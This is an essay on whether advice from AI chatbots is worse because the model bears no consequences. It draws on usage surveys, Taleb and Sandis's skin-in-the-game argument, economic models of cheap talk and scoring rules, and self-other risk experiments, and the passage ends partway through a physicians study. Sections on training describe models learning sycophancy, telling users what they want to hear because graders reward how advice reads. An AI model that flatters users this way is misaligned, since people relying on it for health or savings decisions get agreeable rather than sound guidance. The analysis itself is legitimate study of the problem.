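# Advice from AI Systems That Bear None of the Consequences

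## What does it mean for an adviser to bear no consequences?

An adviser recommends an action that someone else decides on. Doctors, accountants and relatives have long done this, as have large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most human advisers have some stake in their advice, meaning they gain or lose something depending on how it turns out. A language model appears to have none. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have separately asked whether that makes its advice different from a person's, or worse, and their concerns have been rather different.

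Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put $60,000, most of her family's savings, into a bakery that a friend is about to open. If the model recommends investing and the bakery thrives, her family shares the profit and the friend has a business. If the bakery closes within two years, the family loses the money, the friend may lose much more, and the friendship may not survive. If the model advises against investing, the family either avoids a loss or misses a profit, and the friend has to borrow elsewhere or give up the plan. The husband, the children and the friend are all affected parties, meaning people whose lives the decision changes whether or not they take part in the conversation. The model gains and loses nothing in any of these cases, and the company that runs it collects the same subscription fee.

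Requests like hers have become common. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults used AI chatbots in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 34% of adults used chatbots for health reasons, 25% to work out what was causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Gallup estimates that AI advice led 14 million US adults to skip a visit to a healthcare provider within a 30-day period.

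Polls disagree about how many people ask AI for financial advice. In Gallup's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reported that 18% of the US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year turned to AI. Since about three-quarters of adults sought guidance from anyone, that is 13% or 14% of all adults. A TD Bank survey of 2,500 consumers found that 55% had asked an AI model for financial advice, up from 10% a year before, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. Gallup's figure is probably more reliable, because Gallup drew its 5,075 respondents from a panel designed to represent the population. Morga noted in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) that only 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

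The best count of personal questions comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of 1 million conversations and found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of them. Of these conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Some users said they came to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they may have had no other adviser.

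### The routes by which results reach an adviser

The most obvious way for an adviser to share the consequences is through money. An accountant who takes a share of the bakery as payment gains or loses with it, but one who bills by the hour earns the same fee either way, so even a professional may have no financial stake in the result. The model owns nothing, and the company's income does not depend on how bakeries do.

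A bad recommendation can also damage an adviser's reputation. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis count this as a real exposure, since a surgeon with a visible record of mistakes earns less afterwards. They add that reputation fails as a check when the harm is hidden, when it comes late or when the adviser can shift the blame. All three are true of the bakery. A scandal over dangerous medical answers could hurt an AI company badly, but nobody outside the family would connect the bakery's closure with a conversation two years earlier.

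An adviser can also lose the client. An accountant with eighty clients notices when one leaves. An AI model has no income to lose, and the company that sells it, with millions of subscribers, notices only when a great many leave together. Even then, they may be leaving over advice that was sound but unwelcome.

The law holds some human advisers to a higher standard than others. According to MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, a financial adviser who breaches a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone who depends on one's judgement, risks regulatory penalties, civil liability and sometimes criminal charges. Stockbrokers and insurance agents may owe a weaker duty, and a sister who gives her opinion over dinner owes none. No regulator can penalise an AI model. Whether a court would hold the company behind it to account is "really unresolved", according to Sebastian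 Benthall of New York University's law school, quoted in IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

Guilt or sympathy holds the sister back, because she will see the family every week. Taleb and Sandis emphasise such feelings. They favour small municipalities over central governments partly because local officials feel shame in front of the people they have harmed, whereas "spreadsheets do not make people feel shame." A chatbot complicates this argument because it produces the language of sympathy very well. When Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked GPT-5.2 what to do after losing more than a quarter of one's life savings, the reply began with an apology and reassurance, and only then gave advice, according to Vereckey in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*.

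Whether a model has anything corresponding to guilt is disputed, but it could feel guilty about a result only if it learned of the result. The conversation normally ends before the bakery opens. Anthropic is hardly better informed, and concedes that its transcripts do not show how people acted on the guidance they received. Some products store earlier conversations, and a user may come back and report what happened, but nobody is obliged to.

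The company, unlike any single user, sees the advice in bulk. Taleb and Sandis argue that if one action in a thousand ends in tragedy, a person may not perform thousands of them and plead each time that the odds were small. They had other cases in mind, but the argument applies directly to AI. A human adviser meets the bakery question a few times in a career, while a model may answer versions of it every hour. At that volume, the company could estimate in advance how often harm will occur, even though each case is bad luck for the family involved. On this reasoning, the company is responsible for the rate of harm even where nobody could blame it for a particular loss.

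### No stake, conflict of interest and incompetence

Suppose the woman also consults three people. Her neighbour, a retired accountant, has no stake in her decision, since he is moving abroad and will never learn what she chose. A broker has a conflict of interest, because he will collect a commission if she invests, even if investing is bad for her. Her brother shares her interest in a good outcome, because he will have to support the family if the money is lost, but he cannot read a balance sheet. The neighbour may well give the best advice of the three.

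Criticism of AI advice often slides between these conditions, and so, to a degree, does the theory it leans on. Taleb and Sandis calculate what an agent such as a fund manager can expect to earn when he takes a share of the gains, pays nothing towards the losses, and keeps his position until the first bad period:

expected payoff ≈ γ × E⁺ × F⁺ / (1 − F⁺)

Here γ is the agent's share, E⁺ is the average result in a good period, and F⁺ is the probability that a period is good. The formula does not include the size of the loss in a bad period. If the agent raises the chance of a good period from 60% to 90%, the last factor rises from 1.5 to 9, and he profits even if the rare bad period now costs the client more than all the good ones brought in. He therefore has a reason to prefer small chances of ruin and to hide them.

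This proof is about conflict of interest, and it assumes an agent that stands to gain. If γ is zero, as seems right for a model that earns nothing, the payoff is zero whatever the agent recommends, so the agent has no motive to hide risk or to avoid it. The neighbour is in that position, unlike the broker or a company that profits from use of its chatbot and pays for none of the losses. Some researchers therefore count the model's position as an advantage. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes a study by the MIT economist Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, which concluded that models can help people get around the conflicts of interest of human financial advisers.

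Taleb and Sandis also argue that exposure works as a filter, and this argument does apply to an adviser with no stake at all. Bad drivers crash and leave the road, and a poor forecaster who bets on his own forecasts eventually goes bankrupt. In a footnote they distinguish the "crooks of randomness", whom exposure restrains quickly, from people fooled by randomness, whom it removes only in the long run. The filter therefore addresses incompetence, which raises the question of what removes an AI model that gives confident, bad advice. Users can switch to another model and developers can withdraw the bad one, but both first need to find out that the advice was bad.

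### How a language model learns to give advice

Taleb and Sandis let γ stand for any benefit, monetary or otherwise, and training gives a model something somewhat like a payoff. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's billions of numerical parameters until it is good at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. That text contains many accounts of failed businesses and lost savings, so the model draws on a record of consequences that other people bore. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers to the same request, and developers fit a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Related methods use other sources of feedback. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down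 button, a program checks a sum or a piece of code, or another model applies written principles. Anthropic used this last method to improve relationship advice, having Claude write two responses to each invented situation and a separate copy of Claude grade them.

In these methods, graders usually score an answer soon after the model writes it, without seeing the bakery's accounts from two years later. So the model does get a kind of reward during training, but it depends on how the advice looks to a grader, who bears none of the consequences either.

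### The claim in its strongest form

Taleb and Sandis want a rule that anyone whose actions might harm others must be exposed to some of the damage, "regardless of context." They concede that this may not be sufficient, and cite research on chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. But they call it "certainly necessary" and hold that no other method of managing risk can replace it where one party knows more than the other and disasters are hard to foresee. Their model is Hammurabi's code, which condemned a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector ever will. The penalty need not match the harm in kind and can be financial, provided it is large enough to deter. Where nobody can impose a penalty, they would redesign the system so that errors do less damage.

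Lo applies the idea to AI. He told CNBC in April 2026 that AI clearly has the financial expertise but lacks a fiduciary duty, according to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI’s Ability to Offer Financial Advice*. He said the consequences of a mistake cannot be as serious for a model as for a human adviser, and that without accountability the principle of putting the client first "has no teeth." Elsewhere he said that chatbots "will not go to prison" and that users must carry the responsibility until models can. Lo thinks law and engineering might close this gap, and he is working towards an AI adviser that is "a true fiduciary", as he told The Wall Street Journal in an interview that MIT News summarised.

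Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, doubt that there is anything to penalize. A user feels that she is talking to someone who understands her, a relation they call "advisory intimacy without a subject." The underlying model handles each call separately and keeps no memory of the harm it did in the last one, so a promise to do better is empty. The researchers, product designers, service providers and regulators behind it can each blame the complexity of the system and one another.

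The point about institutions is serious, but the point about memory is weaker than Bertina and Shakeri suppose, because advice can be corrected even if the adviser has no memory. Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship advice as in its predecessor's. Such a change reaches every user at once, which no human profession can match. But Anthropic measured only the manner of the advice, and the results of following it remained unknown.

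The combined claim is that advice deserves reliance only if the adviser stands to lose something when it is bad. On this view, a language model has nothing to lose and nobody is clearly accountable in its place, so greater expertise cannot make it a trustworthy adviser. None of the three sources tests this claim by comparing advice from advisers with and without a stake. Evidence can bear on the claim only after the questions it contains are separated.

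Researchers can test whether having a stake changes the advice by giving the same case to people who have a stake, people who have none, and models. They need the people without a stake because a difference between a model and an accountant who has a stake could come from training or knowledge rather than from the stake.

A model that bears no consequences may give better advice than a person who does, since an accountant who fears a lawsuit might warn every client against any bakery venture. To judge whether the model's advice is worse, one needs its results or an independent standard of good advice. Readers' ratings are a poor substitute because they only measure how advice reads. In a study by Howe and colleagues that Bertina and Shakeri cite, participants rated ChatGPT's replies to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns as more helpful than the columnists' own, yet most still preferred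 to take their own problems to a human.

Giving an AI adviser a stake in the outcome would fix its bad advice only if the lack of a stake caused it. If a model misreads a balance sheet, a penalty helps only if somebody uses it to improve how the model reads. If training rewards agreeable answers, the direct remedy is to change the training. Taleb and Sandis call a stake "necessary", so a model that had nothing to lose and still gave sound advice, in the rare disastrous cases as well as the common ones, would be a counterexample. Identifying such a model would take a long record, because they calculate that when losses follow the familiar eighty-twenty pattern, more than 90% of observations look better than the true average.

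## When will an adviser with nothing at stake tell the truth?

For more than forty years economists have studied advice with small mathematical models, in which an adviser knows something that the client does not and says whatever suits him best. One example will serve for most of them. A project gains the client 6,000 if it succeeds and loses her 10,000 if it fails. If p is the probability of success, her expected result is

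6,000p − 10,000(1 − p) = 16,000p − 10,000

which is positive when p is above 0.625. She has no way of judging p, so she asks an adviser.

If the adviser receives 1% of her gains and pays 1% of her losses, he expects 60p − 100(1 − p). This is also positive when p is above 0.625, so he wants her to take exactly the projects that are good for her. If he keeps his share of the gains but pays nothing towards the losses, he expects 60p and recommends every project. If his employer fines him 100 for a failure and ignores his successes, he expects −100(1 − p) and recommends none. An adviser with no stake expects zero whatever he says and whatever she does, so he has no reason to deceive her, inform her or even work out p.

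### How much a biased adviser can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of advice under a conflict of interest. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk because it affects the adviser only through what the client then does.

To fit the example to their model, we let the client choose what fraction of her 10,000 to put in. The best fraction, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. If she puts in a fraction a, her loss is (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. His loss is (a − x − b)², where b, his bias, is how much more than x he would like her to put in. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) derives losses of this kind from a model in which the investor dislikes risk and the adviser earns a commission on the amount she invests.

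Let b be 0.1. If she took his figures literally, he would say 0.3 whenever the truth was 0.2. She knows that, so she cannot rely on exact figures, but he can still tell her credibly whether x is low or high. Say that "low" means x is below some cut c. She then does best to put in the midpoint of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". An adviser who sees x exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, or he would shift the cut. His own favourite fraction, c + 0.1, therefore has to lie halfway between her two responses:

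c + 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

This gives c = 0.3. She puts in 15% of her money after "low" and 65% after "high". At the cut, he would like her to put in 40%, which is equally far from both.

With more messages, the same reasoning makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

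When the bias b is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so he can use at most two. A bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or above he can convey nothing, and at zero there is no limit and he can report x exactly.

Ottaviani's formulas also give the client's average loss. With b at 0.1, she loses 0.083 if she has no adviser, 0.031 if she interprets the two messages, and only 0.010 if she does what he wants. Doing what he wants works best because she benefits from everything he knows, with only a small constant error. But she would find it hard to keep to this, since once she has heard 0.3 she would rather put in 0.2. She could buy complete honesty by paying him more the less he recommends. If she cannot fine him, that costs her 0.1 on average, which is more than she loses with no advice.

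Some clients do take recommendations at face value. Ottaviani finds that if half of them do, and the adviser cannot tell which, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser overstates x by 0.2, twice his bias. Wary clients subtract the 0.2 and learn the truth, while trusting ones invest too much. Making more clients wary increases the exaggeration, which hurts those who still trust him.

### Why indifference is different from agreement

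An adviser whose bias b is zero still has a stake in the client's decision, because his interests are the same as hers and he wants her to get it right. To represent an adviser with no stake, we can multiply his loss by a weight w, so that it becomes w(a − x − b)², and set w to zero. He then has no interest in the decision, whatever the value of b. So even if an adviser with b = 0 is perfectly honest, we can't conclude that an adviser with no stake will be.

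An adviser with w = 0 loses nothing by being honest, so full honesty is possible, but so is any other behavior. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) points out that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the adviser's words have no connection with the facts, the client ignores them, and neither can do better by changing alone.

An adviser who is indifferent to the facts may still want something. In Wolitzky's example, a seller earns the same from either of two goods. Truthfully naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, so his advice can be useful even though he doesn't care whether the buyer is happy. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are. If the seller slightly prefers to sell one of the goods, that preference would seem to decide what he says, whatever the facts are, because he has no other reason to choose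 one message over the other.

People often have a slight preference for telling the truth. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment on biased recommendations, most subjects showed a limited aversion to lying. So the retired neighbour who is moving abroad will probably tell the woman with the bakery what he really thinks even though he gains nothing by it, but he may not have looked at the accounts first.

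### What it is worth to find out

Suppose p is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the adviser can find out which with a day's work. If he doesn't do the work, his best estimate is 0.6, just under the threshold, and he advises against the project. If he does, half the time he learns that p is 0.9 and the project is worth 4,400 to the client, and otherwise he still advises against it. The day's work is therefore worth 2,200 to her on average.

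The day's work is worth 22 to the adviser with a 1% share. If he values his day at 200, he will not spend it on her project, and he would need a share of more than 9% to do so. A small stake can therefore give an adviser exactly the right threshold and still leave him badly informed. With no stake, he will not do the work if he puts any value on his day. When he tells her that he would advise against the project, he is sincere, because he would advise against it at 0.6.

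Economic theory gives some support to the idea that advisers tend to fall short in effort. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) shows that an adviser who must pay for information, and pays less for a rougher version, passes on everything he gathers, even if he has a conflict of interest. If he planned to withhold a detail, he would save money by not looking for it. Ottaviani similarly finds that an adviser who acts for the client gathers less information than would be best for the two of them together, because he considers only his own benefit from better information, not hers.

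An adviser's ignorance also makes his bias more damaging. Suppose, as Ottaviani does, that the adviser's information is sometimes exactly right and sometimes noise. With a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is 0.3 if his information is always right, but 0.1 if it is right half the time, so that "high" covers nine-tenths of the possibilities. With the same bias and information that is right less than 40% of the time, he can convey nothing.

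Lack of effort is a considerably bigger problem than lying when an adviser has no stake in the outcome. A client who asks only whether the adviser is being honest may get a truthful yes and still lose money because the adviser did too little work.

### Paying for accuracy

One remedy is to pay the adviser for good forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual result into a payment, and a proper one gives the adviser his highest expected payment when he reports what he believes. The best known is the Brier score. In one version, the adviser receives twice the probability he gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities he gave. If he believes success has probability p and reports p, his expected payment is p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, he expects 0.58 if he reports 0.7 but 0.50 if he reports 0.9.

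Proper rules can also encourage effort, because they reward expertise along with honesty, as *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* emphasises. In the example, an adviser who does not investigate forecasts 0.6 and expects a score of 0.52. One who investigates forecasts 0.9 or 0.3 and expects 0.70. At 2,000 per point, the day's work raises his expected pay by 360, so he does it.

That assumes somebody funds the project whatever the adviser forecasts, so there is always a result to score. If the client alone decides, and bases her decision on his forecast, he can gain by lying. Suppose p is 0.3 and she pays him nothing when she declines, since there is no result to score. An honest forecast then earns him nothing. If he says 0.65, she invests, and his expected score is 0.335, worth 670 to him, while her expected loss is 5,200. Suppose instead that she treats a refusal as a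 correct forecast that nothing would happen, and gives him the full score of 1. When p is 0.7, he will say 0.6 because a certain score of 1 is better than an expected 0.58, and she will miss a project worth 1,200.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, traces the problem to the options the client rejects. She can check the forecast for the action she takes, but she can't check the others because those actions were never taken. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the same explanation for why ordinary scoring rules fail here.

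With only two outcomes and one alternative, the client could repair the rule by giving a refusal a score of 0.531, which is the forecaster's expected score at the threshold. The problem is worse with more outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe a choice between the best action, which may lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action whose result is certain. If the best action has four possible outcomes, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad one. He therefore steers the client towards whatever is easy to predict. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tries to remove this incentive by making forecasters compete.

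The client can restore the adviser's honesty about every option by choosing partly at random, as Chen, Kash and Ruberry showed. If she goes against the forecasts one time in twenty, she multiplies the payment in those cases by twenty, so that the expected payment for each forecast is the same as if she were certain to test it. But then she must occasionally put 10,000 into a project she expects to fail, which few people would do with their savings. Chen, Kash and Ruberry therefore also study a client who asks only which action to take.

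### A share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payment schemes can make an adviser honest when he recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the client follows his advice. They conclude that every such scheme amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's result.

Suppose each share pays 0.1% of the result, so that it earns 6 after a success and costs 10 after a failure. The client gives the adviser one share free and offers more at prices that start at zero and rise by 0.10 each time. With the free share, he gains from recommending the project only when p is above 0.625. If p is 0.7, a share is worth 1.20 to him on average, and he buys until the price reaches 1.20. The client can then infer from his purchases that he expects the project to earn her 1,200.

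The client can learn only that average in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no scheme can give the adviser a positive reason to be honest about anything further, such as the chance of one particular outcome, without also giving him a reason to recommend the wrong action. With two outcomes, the average reveals p. But with many outcomes, paying separately for an honest estimate of the risk of ruin would distort the recommendation. This matters because rare disasters are the cases for which Taleb and Sandis want advisers to have a stake.

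When several experts advise and any of them might still change the decision, none can be allowed to profit if the project fails. A sceptic who thinks a bakery will close cannot hold a bet against it, since he would then gain by giving bad advice. Shares are also an expensive way to reward effort, because even experts whose information proves worthless must expect some payment. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for payments that limit how much the client loses by never learning what the information cost the expert to get.

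This is the closest the theory comes to proving that advisers should have skin in the game, but it supports less than Taleb and Sandis claim. A fixed fee is also proper by Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, since it gives the adviser no reason to lie. It doesn't motivate the adviser to be right, but something other than payment could.

### Experts who already care about the decision

These schemes assume that the adviser cares only about what the client pays him. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the forecaster she asks is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster by a proper scoring rule and subtracting whatever he gains from the decision itself.

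Suppose the broker in the investment example collects a commission of 300 if the client invests. The simplest of Boutilier's rules pays him 300 if she does not. He then earns the same either way and gains nothing by misleading her. But Boutilier notes that this rule provides no positive incentive to tell the truth. It removes the broker's conflict of interest but leaves him with no stake. To give him a reason to be accurate, the client has to add a score. She can use an ordinary one only if she will learn the result whatever she decides, as the mayor will learn whether it rained.

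An expert who already wants what the client wants needs no compensation to tell the truth. Boutilier shows that misreporting does limited harm when the client knows the expert's interests only roughly. If she can place each of his possible gains within a range 100 wide, he can gain at most 200 by misreporting, or 100 if she always assumes the same point in the range. He is most tempted to misreport close to the threshold where her best decision changes, and a wrong decision there harms her least.

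### Reputation and the advice nobody hears

Most professionals hold no shares in their clients' projects, but they do have a reputation to lose. In two recent models, this risk makes advisers too cautious, although one might expect it to encourage good advice, as a small stake would.

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an adviser of unknown ability who recommends either a risky project or a safe course. If the project goes ahead, everyone sees whether it worked and thinks better or worse of him. If he recommends the safe course, there is no outcome to judge him by, so his reputation doesn't change. The market can't tell how confident he was in a project, so it judges him as though the project had average odds. A borderline project fails more often than that, so an adviser who recommends one expects his reputation to suffer on average. He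 therefore recommends the safe course instead, even if he shares the client's interests completely.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, give a formula for an adviser who cares only about his reputation. If a success gains him S and a failure costs him F, he recommends the project when

p ≥ F / (S + F)

If the adviser gains 100 from a success and loses 300 from a failure, his threshold is 0.75, while the client's is 0.625. He therefore never brings her the project with p = 0.7, which would earn her 1,200 on average. She will not complain, because she does not know that it existed. Lukyanov and Vlasova add that if failures grow more damaging relative to successes as an adviser becomes better known, the most respected advisers will be the most cautious.

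Paying the adviser after a failure corrects his caution at a lower cost than a bonus for success. In this example, either a bonus of 80 or a payment of 133 after a failure lowers his threshold to 0.625. If the projects he recommends succeed 80% of the time, the bonus costs 64 per recommendation and the payment after failure costs 27. The bonus costs more because it goes mostly to safe projects that he would have recommended anyway. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that the payment after failure is cheaper in general, but they also find that correcting all of the caution is never worth the cost, because the last projects it would add barely break even.

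Their conclusion depends on the adviser not knowing how able he is. They note that earlier work found the bias can reverse if he does know, and he may then recommend too many risky projects. They also don't consider how much effort he puts into finding out the odds. An adviser with no reputation at stake would at least be free of this kind of caution, which counts in favour of the neighbour who is moving abroad.

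### Which assumptions hold for a trained model

A language model resembles the adviser with no stake, because its training reward, the nearest thing it has to a payoff, seldom depends on the results of its advice. But the model is seldom neutral between answers, since training has already made some more likely than others. Wolitzky's point about slight preferences therefore applies especially strongly, and the model is closer to the seller with stock to clear than to the neighbour. If graders liked encouraging answers, the model will tend to encourage the client whether p is 0.3 or 0.9, and if they liked caution, it will tend to discourage her in both cases.

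The economic models also assume an adviser who works out his own advantage each time he is asked. An AI model in use normally receives no reward for the answer it is giving. It responds in ways that were rewarded during training, so a client cannot improve its advice by promising it 1% of the gains. Only someone who controls the training can tie reward to the results of the advice, and only if they learn what those results were. The schemes of Boutilier and of Oesterheld and Conitzer both require this knowledge of the results.

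Unlike a human adviser, a language model gives up none of its own time to look into a client's situation, and its developer pays for the computing. The client may still see the same signs of low effort. If graders score a fluent guess as highly as an answer that first asks for the accounts, training does not encourage the model to ask. The reassuring result that advisers pass on all they have gathered does not apply, because it assumes that the adviser spends effort on each piece of information with this client in mind. A language model acquires most of its knowledge before it is trained to give advice, so its answer may well leave out something relevant.

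The reputation at stake is mainly the developer's. The central assumption of the 2025 models fits the developer's position well in medicine, where a dangerous answer can cause a scandal but nobody reports on the patient whom a chatbot sent to a doctor unnecessarily. The developer therefore has reason to train its model to be cautious about medical questions. It has much less reason to do so for the bakery, since nobody would trace the bakery's failure to its model.

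## Do human advisers recommend what they would choose for themselves?

Patients who ask a doctor what she would do in their place are assuming that people judge better, or at least more honestly, when they have to live with the result. Psychologists test this assumption by comparing what people choose for themselves with what they choose or recommend for someone else, a gap known as a self-other difference. If having a stake changes people's judgement, a gap should appear, and its direction would suggest how advice goes wrong when the adviser has nothing to lose. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with small sums or imaginary patients. A few economists have instead studied what estate agents, physicians and financial advisers did when they were selling their own houses, receiving medical care themselves or investing their own savings.

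### Choosing for someone else in experiments

In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between a sure $50 and a coin toss for $100, sometimes for herself and sometimes for a stranger. If she picks the coin toss more often for the stranger, she takes more risk for others than for herself. To combine experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the average difference between the two kinds of choice by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

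*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 78 comparisons of the risks people take for others and for themselves, from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. The average difference was close to zero (0.009), but only because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. People took more risk for others in decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask somebody out (0.55), and less in medical decisions (−0.27). There was almost no difference in financial decisions (0.01).

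In financial decisions, people took less risk for others than for themselves when every outcome was a loss (−0.26), and perhaps slightly more when every outcome was a gain (0.16, which narrowly missed statistical significance). There was almost no difference (−0.02) when a choice could end in either a gain or a loss, as an investment in a friend's bakery can.

An earlier meta-analysis, Pavel Atanasov's *Risk preferences in choices for self and others*, covered 28 results from 18 studies, all from before 2012. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, people were more cautious for others overall (an effect of 0.15). The effect was 0.33 where a loss was possible and −0.06, not reliably different from zero, where people could only gain. Atanasov gives caution a positive sign and Batteux and colleagues give it a negative one, but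 both find that people are more careful with other people's losses. They disagree about choices that could bring either a gain or a loss, which Atanasov counts among those with a possible loss.

Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found a slight average shift towards risk, of 0.10, when people decided for others. In imaginary problems with high stakes, however, the shift was strongly towards caution, between −0.66 and −0.78. Because the average depends so much on which studies are included, it makes little sense to say that people in general are bolder or more timid on someone else's behalf.

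These experiments also differ from real advice. Batteux and colleagues excluded studies of advice and kept only those in which one person decided for another who had no say. An adviser knows that the client can refuse, which may make him either freer or more careless. The financial experiments nearly all involved two- or three-digit sums, and those that paid out real money usually paid a few dollars or pounds. Nobody has run such an experiment with $60,000 of a family's savings. Every relationship study used or adapted the same set of scenarios.

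Professionals might behave differently from students, since they decide for others every day. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gave 271 financial advisers at a Norwegian trade union a decision about a pension, either their own or a client's. On a nine-point scale of preference for the riskier plan, they averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for a client, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a simple count of choices, they did pick the riskier plan less often for clients, but Mayiwar had not committed to that measure in advance. Another 1,066 people, mostly leaders and employees in Norwegian organisations, made similar decisions about layoffs or salaries and showed no difference on either measure.

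### Why the differences point in opposite directions

One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People usually take a sure gain rather than gamble for a bigger one, but will gamble to escape a sure loss. If people feel another person's gains and losses less strongly, both tendencies should weaken when they choose for someone else. A man who would bet double or nothing to avoid losing $500 might tell his friend to accept the same loss. The financial results of Batteux and colleagues roughly fit this prediction, with people taking slightly more risk for others than for themselves when choosing among gains, and slightly less when choosing among losses.

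If this is right, an adviser with no stake has an advantage, because a good decision should not depend on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. But Mayiwar's study of professionals gives the idea little support. The professionals took more risk when the problem was worded in terms of losses, and deciding for someone else did not reliably weaken the effect.

Weaker feelings cannot easily explain why people are bold with a friend's love life and careful with a friend's health. Batteux and colleagues consider an account based on social values, in which people choose for others what their society approves of. Most people admire someone who dares to ask for a date, but few admire gambling with a patient's life. This account fits the results, but they concede that it is hard to use for prediction, because it is difficult to say in advance which risks a society values.

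Fear of blame may matter more for the comparison with AI, since blame is itself a stake. Atanasov proposes that people who choose for others try harder to avoid blame for losses than to get credit for gains, which would make them cautious whenever a loss is possible. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts that the same fear may lead people to gamble rather than accept a sure loss on a friend's behalf, because they would be clearly responsible for the sure loss, while the result of a gamble would be partly due to luck. Fear of blame can therefore explain either caution or risk-taking, depending on whether people expect more blame for a failed gamble or for accepting a sure loss.

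Few experiments have varied accountability directly. In one by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, which Batteux and colleagues describe, participants took more risk with other people's investments than with their own. When the experimenters held them accountable, they became more careful and the difference disappeared. This is about the clearest laboratory evidence that having a stake changes what people choose for others.

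A stake might also affect how closely people attend to the decision. In *Risk preference and choice stochasticity during decisions for other people* (Rigoli, Preller and Dolan, 2018), 40 people each made 600 choices between taking half of a sum for certain and gambling for all or nothing at even odds. Half of the choices were for themselves and half were for the next participant, a stranger who later received one of the results in cash. The choosers gained and lost nothing from the choices they made for the stranger, so they had about as little stake in them as a laboratory study allows.

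Participants gambled 57% of the time for the stranger and 48% for themselves. The size of the sum also influenced their choices slightly less when the money was the stranger's, with an average sensitivity of 0.46 against 0.51. Rigoli and colleagues suggest that people may be less motivated to choose accurately for others, which would match the theoretical prediction that an adviser with no stake makes too little effort. But the gamble and the sure sum always had the same average value, so ignoring the size of the sum was not a mistake. The drop in sensitivity also appeared only among participants who said they wanted to divide the money unequally.

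Fareri, Stasiak and Sokol-Hessner (2022) found the reverse in *Choosing for others changes dissociable computational mechanisms underpinning risky decision-making*. Their 57 participants were more averse to risk, more averse to losses and more consistent when their choices involved a stranger or a close friend than when they chose for themselves alone.

Experiments may differ partly because individuals are inconsistent. *Risk taking on behalf of others (2020)* measured the same people's choices with three methods and found a weak tendency to take less risk with someone else's money. Most participants switched between taking more, less and the same amount of risk for the other person. They still believed that everyone else was more reckless with other people's money than with their own.

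### What physicians recommend to patients

The best-known study of recommendations is *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, which Peter Ubel of Duke University and colleagues published in 2011. They surveyed random samples of US primary care physicians and gave each one of two cases. Some physicians chose a treatment while imagining they were the patient, and the others recommended one to a patient.

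In the first case, a patient with colon cancer can choose between two operations. Each cures 80 patients in 100 without complications. With the first, the other 20 die within two years. With the second, 16 die and four are cured but have chronic diarrhoea, an obstructed bowel, an infected wound or a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body).

In the second case, the patient has caught a new strain of avian influenza that kills 10 people in 100 and puts 30 in hospital for an average of a week. An antibody treatment halves both figures, but it also kills one patient in 100 and permanently paralyses four, usually in the legs.

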